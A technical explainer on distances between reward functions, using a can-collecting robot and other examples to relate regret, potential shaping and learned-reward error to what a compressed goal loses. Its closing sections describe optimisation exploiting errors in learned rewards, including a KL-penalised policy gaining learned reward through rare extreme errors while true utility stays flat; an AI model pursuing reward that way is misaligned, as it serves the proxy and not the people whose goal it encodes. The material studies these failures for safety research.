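# Distances between reward functions as measures of what a compressed goal loses

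## Reward functions, regret and the loss from a compressed goal

A reward function assigns a number to every step an agent can take. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, the reward function is the formal statement of the agent's goal. A reward distance measures how much two reward functions differ in the behaviour they lead to. Researchers developed such distances mainly to check reward functions learned from human data against the ones people had in mind. They apply just as well to an agent that cannot store its full goal and has to act on a smaller version, where they can measure how much reward the agent loses as a result.

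Most interesting goals are too large for an agent to store in full. A complete account of what an office wants from a cleaning robot would run to thousands of conditions, and a real machine has finite memory and little time to decide. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) treats limits on time and computation as a limit on how much information an agent can carry from its beliefs into its actions, so the agent has to compress. From here on, a compressed goal means a reward function that is small enough for the agent to store or compute and that it uses in place of the true one.

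Optimising a compressed goal can cause severe losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), studied stand-in goals that mention only some of the attributes people care about. They proved that if optimising such a goal converges, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which an agent's goal is catastrophic even though the agent cares about all the same attributes as people. In one of its examples, the world consists of the points from 0 to 1, and the stand-in goal is highest at the point where human values are lowest. As optimisation gets stronger, all the probability ends up at that point. Counting the features that survive compression therefore doesn't reliably show how much harm the compressed goal will cause.

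In rate-distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression, a distortion measure quantifies what is lost when an approximation replaces the original. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as a loss of fidelity. In *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, Walsh (2026) defines the loss as the value an agent forgoes by acting on the compressed version, rather than how well the original could be reconstructed.

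### A goal in numbers

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains it with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. Its actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, and, when the battery is low, to return to base and recharge. The dynamics are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

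The chapter leaves most of the other numbers open, so this example assumes that a search brings in two cans on average and a wait brings in one. A search on a high battery leaves it low half the time. A search on a low battery leaves it low half the time and flat the other half. If the battery goes flat, the robot gets no cans, is rescued, and starts the next step fully charged. A start distribution and a discount γ complete the MDP. The start distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state, and this robot always begins with a high battery. The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and here γ = 0.9.

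Formally, a reward function R gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition, that is, to each combination of a state s, an action a and a next state s′. The return of a whole run is the discounted sum

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is the expected return from following it. An optimal policy is one with the highest J. The chapter hypothesises that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising expected return. Whether this is true is a large, separate question, but work on reward distances assumes it is.

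To calculate the expected return of a simple policy, suppose the robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low, and let H and L be its expected returns from those two states. A search yields 2 immediately and leaves the battery high or low with equal probability, so H = 2 + 0.9 × (½H + ½L). Recharging yields nothing and leads to a high battery, so L = 0.9H. Solving the two equations gives H ≈ 13.79. The same method gives the returns of other policies under the true goal and under two compressed goals, one that omits the rescue penalty and one that stores only the sign of each event's reward, so that a rescue counts as −1.

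| Policy | True goal (rescue −3) | Penalty omitted (rescue 0) | Signs only (rescue −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search when high, recharge when low | 13.79 | 13.79 | 13.79 |
| Search when high, toss a coin between recharging and waiting when low | 13.25 | 13.25 | 13.25 |
| Search when high, wait when low | 11.82 | 11.82 | 11.82 |
| Always wait | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Always search | 8.75 | 15.50 | 13.25 |

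Only the bottom row changes, because only the robot that always searches ever needs a rescue.

### Regret, and what to divide it by

Regret is the expected true return lost by following one policy instead of another. If R₁ is the true goal, R₂ is the compressed one, and J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under each, then the regret of following π₂ instead of π₁ is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). A robot that optimises the goal without the penalty will always search, with an expected return of 15.50 under R₂. Its true expected return is 8.75 instead of the 13.79 it could have had, so the regret is 5.04.

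The regret means little on its own because it depends on the scale of the rewards. If the office scored each can at 100 points and each rescue at −300, the regret would be 504 and the robot's behaviour would be the same. Dividing the regret by the best return removes the effect of scale and gives a loss of 37 per cent, but this percentage still changes if a constant is added to every reward. If the office adds one point to every step, whatever the robot does, every policy's return rises by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the loss falls to 21 per cent although no decision changes.

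Dividing by the gap between the best and the worst achievable true return removes both problems:

normalised regret = (J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)) / (max J₁ − min J₁)

Rescaling multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, and a constant shift cancels out of both. For the robot without the penalty, the ratio is exactly 1, because always searching is the best policy under its reward function and no policy has a lower true return. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* for dividing by the range of achievable returns rather than by the size of the numbers in the reward function. If an agent loses a small amount ε and the whole range is barely more than ε, it has lost nearly everything it could lose, however big the individual rewards are. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a similar ratio for decision rules learned from comparisons. It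 divides the largest regret on any input by the largest range on any input, and the two need not come from the same input.

A weakness of the divisor is that it depends on the worst thing the agent could do. If the robot could also drive down the stairs, with a penalty of 1,000 points, the regret of 5.04 would fall to under 1 per cent of the range, even though the office would be served exactly as badly as before. When the worst available outcome is extremely bad, a small normalised regret may therefore still be a loss that matters to someone.

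### Optimal policies or all pairs

Regret compares two policies, and the choice of policies matters a good deal. The natural choice is to compare the policy that is optimal for the true goal with the one that is optimal for the compressed goal. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) bounds the regret between those two. The signs-only goal has zero regret by this measure because it has the same optimal policy as the true goal.

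The signs-only goal does less well further down the ranking. It gives the policy of always searching a return of 13.25, the same as the coin-tossing policy, so a robot that drifts from coin-tossing to always searching loses nothing under that goal. Its true return drops from 13.25 to 8.75. This drop is 89 per cent of the range, the largest loss among all pairs of policies that the compressed goal ranks the wrong way or as equal. Skalse and colleagues use this worst case. They let π₁ and π₂ be any policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and ask how large J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) can get. The two optimal policies always meet the condition, so a bound over all pairs also covers them, but a bound for the optimal policies need not cover every pair.

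If an agent is certain to find the optimum and its environment will never change, the regret between optimal policies is the actual loss and the 89 per cent is a false alarm. Few agents meet both conditions. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, so nobody notices the error. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. The same can happen to the can-collecting robot. If its base closes for repairs and it cannot recharge, the signs-only goal favours always searching, which is the worst policy left. An agent that improves its policy step by step and stops early is also at risk, because it never reaches the one policy on which the two goals agree. However, the all-pairs standard also rejects some compressed goals that would have done no harm in practice.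 Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

### Distances that may be zero

Calculating regret over every pair of policies for every possible compressed goal is laborious, so a distance d(R₁, R₂) is meant to stand in for it. A metric is a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions, obeys the triangle inequality (going from x to z directly is never longer than going through y), and is zero only between a thing and itself. A pseudometric is the same except that two different things can also be at distance zero.

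A distance between reward functions should be able to be zero even when the functions differ. Suppose one reward function doubles the true one, counting each can as 2 and each rescue as −6. Both rank every policy identically, so an agent that swapped one for the other would lose nothing, and a distance meant to track loss should be zero. Potential shaping, which gives some reward early and takes it back later, also leaves the ranking unchanged. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) recommends pseudometrics for the same reason: reward functions may differ numerically and still induce the same optimal policies.

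The triangle inequality also helps when the true goal is hard to consult, for example when each query takes an hour of an expert's time. Gleave and colleagues suggest finding a good proxy once, within distance ε of the true goal, and comparing every later candidate with the proxy. The candidate's distance from the true goal is then at most its distance from the proxy plus ε. Similarly, if a goal is compressed in two stages, the final version's distance from the original is at most the sum of the distances introduced at each stage.

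Symmetry is a less suitable requirement, because regret is not symmetric. If the office follows the goal without the penalty, it loses the full range of true return. If it follows the true goal and its return is measured without the penalty, the loss is 15.50 − 13.79 = 1.71 out of a range of 5.50, or 31 per cent. A symmetric distance that bounds regret in both directions has to be large enough for the greater regret.

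### Sound and complete

Skalse and colleagues set two demands, and they serve as the test for every distance in the rest of this subject. The first is that a small distance should guarantee a small loss. A pseudometric d is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

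In words, if the compressed goal rates π₂ at least as high as π₁, then moving from π₁ to π₂ lowers the true return by at most U times the distance times the range of achievable true returns. The inequality multiplies by the range on the right-hand side instead of dividing the regret by it, because the range is zero when every policy has the same true return. The same U must hold for all pairs of reward functions. If it could vary from pair to pair, an engineer who measured a distance of 0.01 could not use it to bound the loss.

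The second demand runs the other way: a large distance should mean that a large loss is possible. A pseudometric is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The definition also requires d = 0 when neither reward function distinguishes between any policies. Both sides of the inequality are then zero whatever the value of d, so the inequality alone does not constrain d.

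Either demand is trivial to meet alone. A distance of 1 between any two different reward functions is sound with U = 1, since normalised regret never exceeds 1, but it is useless because it puts a reward function as far from twice itself as from its negative. A distance that is always 0 is complete, since one can take π₁ and π₂ to be the same policy, but it can't show that a compressed goal loses anything. When a distance d meets both demands and the true goal distinguishes between policies, the worst normalised regret over all pairs must lie between L · d and U · d, so the distance tracks the loss up to a constant factor. How useful that is depends on the size of the constants, which the definitions leave open. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) applies both demands to a related problem, where an observer infers a person's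 goal from behaviour and wants to know how much a slightly wrong model of that behaviour distorts the inference.

Both definitions hold the environment fixed, which completeness requires. Gleave and colleagues point out that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. In their example, the world moves to a random next state whatever the agent does, so all policies earn the same return and no choice can cause regret. A complete distance would then have to be zero between every two reward functions. In the can-collecting robot's office, the same distance would have to be positive between a goal with the rescue penalty and a goal without it. A distance computed from the reward functions alone cannot do both, because it has no information about the dynamics.

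## When two reward functions express the same goal

Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, and potential shaping both preserve the ranking of policies. S′-redistribution also preserves it, but only while the dynamics stay the same.

### One-off choices

The simplest case is a single choice between gambles. Suppose an agent values a bronze, a silver and a gold medal at 0, 4 and 6. It prefers a certain silver to a coin toss between bronze and gold, because the toss is worth only 3 on average. Multiplying the values by 10 and adding 5 gives 5, 45 and 65. The toss is now worth 35, so the agent still takes the silver. Squaring the original values gives 0, 16 and 36, which keeps the medals in the same order, but the toss is now worth 18, so the agent prefers it to the silver.

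Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, trace the general rule to von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on utility in the 1940s. Under this rule, two utility functions give the same preferences between gambles exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A proof in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) shows why. If an agent follows one policy with probability λ and another otherwise, its expected utility is the same weighted average of the two policies' utilities. When two utility functions rank all policies alike, one expected utility must be an increasing function f of the other. Because f must also preserve every such average, it must be a straight line, f(t) = at + b with a > 0.

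The added constant can vary with the situation, as long as the agent can't influence which situation it faces. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) covers this case for language models, where a reward function scores each answer to a prompt. Adding a bonus that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences between answers nor the optimal policy. In a longer task, however, an agent's actions affect which state comes next, so a bonus for being in a certain state would attract the agent to that state unless the reward function later subtracted the bonus.

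### Potential shaping

Potential shaping includes the repayment. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the agent enters a state, it receives the state's potential times the discount factor. One step later it loses the full potential, which, discounted for that step, exactly cancels what it received.

In an example with two states, A and B, and a discount of 0.9, moving from A to B earns 1 and every other transition earns 0. The potential is 0 at A and 10 at B. After shaping, moving from A to B earns 1 + 9 − 0 = 10, moving from B to A earns 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, staying at B earns 0 + 9 − 10 = −1, and staying at A still earns 0. Three of the four rewards have changed, but starting at A and alternating between the states forever has the same discounted return, which is 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 5.263 under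 the original rewards and 10 − 9 + 8.1 − 7.29 + … = 5.263 under the shaped ones.

| Policy | From A, original | From A, shaped | From B, original | From B, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between A and B for ever | 5.263 | 5.263 | 4.737 | −5.263 |
| Go to B and stay there | 1 | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Go to A and stay there | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

From B, every policy loses exactly 10, the potential of B. This happens because the shaping terms telescope, meaning that each one cancels part of the next. Over T steps they add up to

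[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

As T grows, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. This argument doesn't depend on the dynamics, so it holds in every environment with the same states, actions and discount. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) develop the physics analogy behind the name in *Calculus on MDPs*. The energy needed to move something against a conservative force such as gravity depends only on where the path starts and ends.

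Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential-based shaping. With a discount of 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to each step. If the task can end, however, discounting no longer shrinks the final potential towards zero, so the potential has to be zero wherever the task ends. A potential of −10 everywhere violates this condition, and the extra point per step favours policies that make the task last longer. Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent enters the state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so the cancellation also fails if someone revises the potential in between. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) accordingly states the classical guarantee for potentials that do not change over time.

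Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential shaping to guide a learning agent without changing its goal. They also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the rewards other than positive scaling and potential shaping can make a worse policy optimal. Jenner and colleagues extended the converse, for added rewards, to cases where the designer already knows that some transitions are impossible. Their proof requires that whenever a state has two possible next states, different actions can lead to them.

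A bonus for progress can prevent agents from learning a task if steps backwards don't cancel it. In an experiment in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026), simulated agents had to find their way across a small grid to a goal. One bonus rewarded every step towards the goal but did not penalize steps away from it. An agent could collect a discounted total of about 2 by going back and forth between two neighbouring squares, which is comparable to the return from reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

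Proper shaping preserves the ranking of policies but can still change how an agent learns. On a grid with a line of lava, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, whereas one based on straight-line distance had no clear effect on learning speed and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted more deaths because their potentials were negative away from the goal and zero wherever a run ended. Halfway along the path, a step into lava therefore gave an immediate reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole run, dying earned no more from the shaping than reaching the goal did, but an untrained agent has not yet learned that. Even when two reward functions have zero regret between them, agents trained on them can therefore behave differently during learning.

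### S′-redistribution

Potential shaping preserves the differences in return between individual runs from the same start. S′-redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in their paper on invariance, preserves only averages over the next state, S′. Two reward functions differ by S′-redistribution if they give the same expected reward for every state and action.

Suppose an action tosses a fair coin. One reward function gives 2 for heads and 0 for tails, and another gives 1 either way. Both give the action an expected reward of 1, so every policy has the same expected return under both. The two functions are therefore equivalent for an agent that maximises expected return, though a person who dislikes risk would not call them the same goal. Rewards for impossible transitions can also take any value without affecting expected return, since those transitions never occur.

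When the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery, half the time it brings in two cans and earns 2, and half the time its battery runs out and it earns −3, so its average reward is −0.5. The robot could store that average instead of the two separate rewards, and every policy would still have the same expected return.

This works only while the odds stay the same. If the office fits a better battery that goes flat in one low-battery search out of ten, the true expected reward for such a search rises to 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. The best policy is now to search all the time, with an expected return of 16.48. A robot that still has −0.5 in memory will keep going back to recharge, and its expected return will be 13.79.

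A change in dynamics can make the error arbitrarily large. For example, payments of 101 for heads and −99 for tails average 1 on a fair coin, but 81 on a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any state and action whose dynamics change, S′-redistribution under the old dynamics can produce any expected reward under the new ones.

### The policy-ordering theorem

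Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. The shaping must use the environment's discount factor, and the redistribution must use its transition dynamics. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

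Scaling, shaping and redistribution preserve the ranking of policies, because scaling multiplies all expected returns by the same positive number, shaping shifts them all equally, and redistribution leaves them unchanged. It is harder to prove the converse, that two reward functions which rank policies the same way differ only by these transformations. Skalse's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proves it using the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy makes each transition. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all transitions, of this frequency times the reward. Returns are therefore linear in the frequencies, much as expected utility is linear in probabilities, and the argument from one-off choices applies again. If the rankings agree, then J₁ = aJ₂ + b with a > 0, where scaling accounts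 for a and shaping for b.

Skalse then shows, by counting dimensions, that reward functions with identical returns for every policy differ only by shaping and redistribution. With n states and m actions, a full table of rewards has n²m entries. Redistribution can vary nm(n − 1) of them freely, because keeping the average reward unchanged fixes one entry for each state and action. Shaping adds n degrees of freedom, one per state, or n − 1 if the average potential at the start has to be zero to keep returns the same. The total matches the dimension of the set of reward functions that give every policy the same return, so no other change preserves those returns.

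The same count shows how much of a reward table is redundant. With 10 states and 4 actions, the table has 400 entries. Redistribution and shaping account for 370 dimensions. That leaves 30 numbers, three for each state, to determine the ranking, and one of the 30 only sets the scale.

### Three standards of sameness

One possible standard is that the two reward functions rank policies the same way in one environment. A weaker standard requires only that they have the same optimal policies there. The robot's signs-only goal, which counts a rescue as −1 instead of −3, meets only the weaker standard, because it rates always searching as highly as a policy with a much better true return.

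The weaker standard permits drastic changes. Skalse and colleagues show that every permitted change amounts to assigning any new value to each state, choosing rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value, and making every other action fall short by any amount. One result is a reward function that gives 0 for an optimal action and −1 for any other. An agent with this reward function has only a list of correct actions, without the reasons for them, so it has no basis for choosing another if one of those actions becomes unavailable.

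Under another standard, two reward functions express the same goal if they have the same optimal policies under all dynamics. Scaling and shaping meet this standard, but the robot's averaged reward of −0.5 does not, as the new battery showed. Meeting this standard does not always imply the same ranking of policies, either. In a world with a single state and three levers, one reward function might give the levers rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and another 0, 1.5 and 2. Only one dynamics is possible with a single state, and the best policy under both functions is always to pull the last lever. A policy that pulls the last lever 60 per cent of the time and the first lever otherwise averages 1.2 per step under both functions, which is better than always pulling the middle lever under the first function but worse under the second.

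| Pair of reward functions | Same optimal policies in one environment | Same ranking in one environment | Same optimal policies under all dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's true goal and signs only | Yes | No | No |
| Robot's true goal and the averaged −0.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Levers paying 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1.5, 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two-state example, original and shaped | Yes | Yes | Yes |

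Two reward functions can rank policies the same way under all dynamics even when no combination of scaling and shaping turns one into the other. Skalse and Abate give an example in which only one action in one state is ever rewarded. The first reward function gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to another, and the second swaps the two amounts. Under any dynamics, both functions rank policies only by how often they take the rewarded action.

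Two reward functions that rank policies the same way at one discount may rank them differently at another. In the two-state example, the preference reverses if the discount drops to 0.5 but the shaped rewards are still those computed for 0.9. Under the original rewards, alternating from A is worth 1.33 and going to B and staying there is worth 1. Under the shaped rewards, alternating is worth 6.67 and staying at B is worth 9. By contrast, Skalse and Abate note that if two reward functions rank policies the same way for one start distribution, they do so for all of them.

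### Detail an agent can discard

If a compressed goal differs from the true one only by scaling, shaping and redistribution, then no pair of policies has positive regret and the lost detail makes no difference in that environment. A distance that is both sound and complete must be zero for all pairs of reward functions that differ only in these ways, and positive for all other pairs. Skalse and colleagues meet this requirement in their STARC distances by canonicalisation, which replaces each reward function with a standard representative of all those equivalent to it.

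How much an agent should discard depends on what it expects to change. It can safely drop detail that only shaping could restore, whatever the dynamics, as long as the discount stays the same. Averaging over next states removes far more entries from a full table (360 of the 400 in the example with 10 states), but the averaged rewards depend on the current transition probabilities. An agent that may later move to a different environment should therefore keep the separate rewards if it has room to store them.

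The standard representative is not necessarily the one that takes the least memory to store. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) describes a way to search among equivalent reward functions for one that is easier for people to read, by training a neural network to supply the potential. The same kind of search could look for one that takes less memory. In the two-state example, the original table could take less memory than the shaped table because it has one non-zero entry instead of three.

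## Why distances on parameters, reward values and test samples mislead

Most comparisons of reward functions use something easy to measure: the parameters, the reward values, the error on a test set, or the behaviour of a policy trained on the reward function. None of these reliably measures how much true return an agent loses by optimising a compressed goal. Two functions can be far apart by these measures even though they express the same goal, or close together even though they lead to very different behaviour.

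### Parameters

Many reward functions in robotics are weighted sums of features, and the weights are their parameters. Suppose the can-collecting robot's reward is w₁ times the number of cans plus w₂ times their total deposit in euros. If every can carries a deposit of €0.10, the weights (1, 0), (0, 10) and (101, −1,000) all give one point per can. The weights (1, 0) and (101, −1,000) are about 1,005 apart, yet they define the same reward function. Neural networks have a similar redundancy, since swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, can change many weights without changing any output.

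Two sets of weights can also be close together and still lead to different choices. Suppose cans and bottles are worth half a point each, and the robot can take a route with 50 cans, worth 25 points, or a route with 52 bottles, worth 26. Under compressed weights of 0.51 per can and 0.49 per bottle, the cans score 25.5 and the bottles 25.48, so the robot takes the can route. If these are the only two routes, it has lost the whole range of achievable reward. Robotics researchers often measure closeness by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. Here the alignment is 0.9998, where 1 is perfect agreement.

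With a thousand times as many cans and bottles, the robot would lose 1,000 points at the same alignment. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, prove that in general no alignment below 1 limits the loss, and neither does a small mean squared error between the weights. In one of their examples, a robot steers along smooth curves to a target, and its user cares equally about short paths and gentle ones. The estimated weights (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally well aligned with the user's weights of (0.5, 0.5). On one task, (0.4, 0.6) loses 0.08 points and (0.6, 0.4) loses 0.52. With the target in a different place, (0.4, 0.6) loses 0.17 and (0.6, 0.4) loses nothing.

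Distances between weights can mislead because the best path can shift abruptly as the weights change. A robot may take the same tight path around an obstacle for a wide range of weights, then switch to the other side once the weight on path length is high enough. Within such a range, errors in the weights don't change the path. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that imperfectly aligned weights can still lead to the optimal solution.

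To see how often alignment misleads, Wilde and Alonso-Mora simulated a car-like robot, a driving task and a robot arm serving drinks. They drew weights at random, treated some as a user's and the rest as estimates, and measured the correlation between each estimate's alignment with the user's weights and the reward it would earn. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.45, and for individual users and tasks it ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. Because the estimates were random, many were probably further from the user's weights than a good learner's would be, and the correlation might be different among estimates that are all fairly accurate.

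### Reward values

Comparing the rewards themselves avoids the problem of redundant weights. The usual measure is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose an agent must choose one of four options with true utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, using one of three approximations of those utilities.

| Approximation | L2 distance from the truth | True utility of the chosen option | Loss as a share of the range |
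|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0, 1, 2.6, 2.5 | 0.78 | 2 | One third |
| B: 5, 15, 25, 35 | 42.1 | 3 | None |
| C: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3.0 | 3 | None |

Reward function B is ten times the true reward plus 5, so it ranks all policies correctly even though it is very far from the true reward. A is much closer, but its small errors fall on the two best options and reverse their order.

C identifies the best option but doesn't show how the others compare. An agent that learns a goal by watching someone else may be unable to do better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches a learner whose average regret per step approaches zero. The observer can match the learner's best choices by assigning all the reward to whatever action the learner took last. But no method can guarantee that the observer's average L2 error will shrink, because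 the learner's behaviour need not reveal how good the rejected actions are. C has zero regret between optimal policies, but over all pairs of policies it can lose two thirds of the range, because it rates the first three options equally.

A distance close to zero doesn't rule out the worst possible result. Skalse and colleagues point out that a tiny multiple of a reward function is very close to its negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders. If the true utilities are 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 and the approximation reverses their signs, the distance is about 0.0075. An agent that maximises the approximation picks the worst option, so its normalised regret is 1.

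Small errors in reward values do limit the loss in absolute terms. A overrates the third option by 0.6 and underrates the fourth by 0.5, so choosing the third instead of the fourth can cost at most 1.1, and it actually costs 1. Gleave and colleagues prove a general version for the two optimal policies:

regret ≤ 2K / (1 − γ) × average absolute difference in reward

The average is over a coverage distribution, the distribution of transitions on which the two functions are compared. K is large enough that, at every time step, neither optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. The bound also holds for the tiny utilities with reversed signs, but their whole range is tiny too. An engineer who has fixed the scale of the rewards and knows the range could therefore use the bound. Without that knowledge, the engineer could infer little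 from a small average difference about the share of achievable return that the agent might lose.

Rescaling both functions to a standard size would deal with B and the tiny utilities, but not with potential shaping. In the two-state example, the original and shaped rewards are 13.5 apart, though they rank all policies identically. Rescaling both tables so that their squared entries add up to 1 still leaves a distance of 0.77, out of a maximum of 2.

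### Error on a test set

When there are too many transitions to compare two reward functions in full, a sample can be used instead, but it may omit the transitions where the functions differ. Suppose the office tests the goal without the rescue penalty on records from a robot that recharges whenever its battery is low. That robot never runs flat, so the compressed goal gives the correct reward for every recorded transition and the test error is zero. But a robot that optimises this goal will always search, which is the worst policy available.

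If one transition in a thousand in the records were a rescue, the average error would still be only 0.003. In the long run, a robot that always searches needs a rescue on a quarter of its steps, so the average error on its own transitions is 0.75, 250 times as high. Skalse and colleagues note that optimising a reward function necessarily shifts the distribution of transitions, and a test only guarantees accuracy on the distribution it sampled. The same limitation applies to pairwise accuracy, the share of human comparisons that a language model's reward function predicts correctly.

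More data of the same kind does not always help. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse reward functions learned from people's choices between pairs of options. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that people are more likely to choose an option the more its reward exceeds its rival's. The standard method picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With n comparisons, the typical error over the recorded pairs shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. But Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which an agent that maximises the learned reward loses at least 0.1 reward on average, for every n above 1.

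A low average error can hide a large error on a pair that people rarely compared. If the learned difference in reward is wrong by 1 on one comparison in 10,000 and correct on all the others, the root-mean-square error is 0.01. An agent that searches for the highest learned reward will tend to find options whose learned reward is too high.

Zhu and colleagues also analyse a pessimistic method that solves the four-action problem. It considers all the weights that fit the data within a margin of error, and scores each policy by the lowest reward any of those weights would give it. The agent's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This guarantee requires the data to cover what the best policy does, but not what bad policies do, because the method marks down options with little data behind them. An agent with a compressed goal could do something similar, but it would also have to store where the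 compression is unreliable.

#### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another common precaution is to penalise the agent for departing from a trusted starting policy, which should keep it near the transitions the data cover. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Zhu and colleagues present their analysis as a reason to use such penalties. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail if the errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

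Suppose that, under the starting policy, the probability of an error greater than t is 1/t². An error above one million has a probability of one in a trillion. If the agent raises this probability to one in 100,000, its average learned reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. By favoring rarer and larger errors, the agent can increase its learned reward without limit for almost no KL penalty, while the true utility does not rise. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 would take a KL divergence of at least 50.

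The penalty works better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, it grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed. They tested two open reward models for language and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, though they doubt that errors are independent of true utility in practice. The result for heavy tails shows that bad policies with a low penalty exist, but training might not find them. A finite reward table has a largest entry, so its errors can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but a few rare and very large errors could have much the same effect.

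### Training a policy and watching it

A tester can instead train a policy on the compressed goal and measure the policy's true return. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. It measures something close to regret, but it can lead the tester to reject good reward functions and accept bad ones.

Testing a reward function by training a policy on it rejects a good function when training fails for some other reason. For example, a tester who saw only the early deaths in the lava experiment described earlier might have concluded that the goal was wrong. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes cases where training sometimes fails or produces policies of very uneven quality, and where trying out a policy is expensive or dangerous.

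The method accepts a bad function when the error doesn't affect the test. The agent described earlier, which ranks its second and third choices in the wrong order, passes every test in which it can reach its first choice. Gleave and colleagues give another example on a small grid with a cliff. Two of their reward functions have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but on a slippery floor one of them favours a detour away from the edge, which loses 1 point but avoids the risk of a fall that loses 4.

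They also found a false positive in a maze where a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They used two versions of a method that trains a reward function and a policy together from an expert's demonstrations. The resulting policies had average returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the −5.19 from training on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the two learned reward functions had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were apparently reasonable along the paths of the original policies but misleading elsewhere.

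Results in one environment may be a poor guide to results in another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that a result can be near-perfect in training while the share of the best reward earned in a test environment is arbitrarily close to zero. In their simulations, the average correlation between results in training and test environments was 0.44 for the car-like robot, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. Testing in several varied environments would be more informative, but each one adds work.

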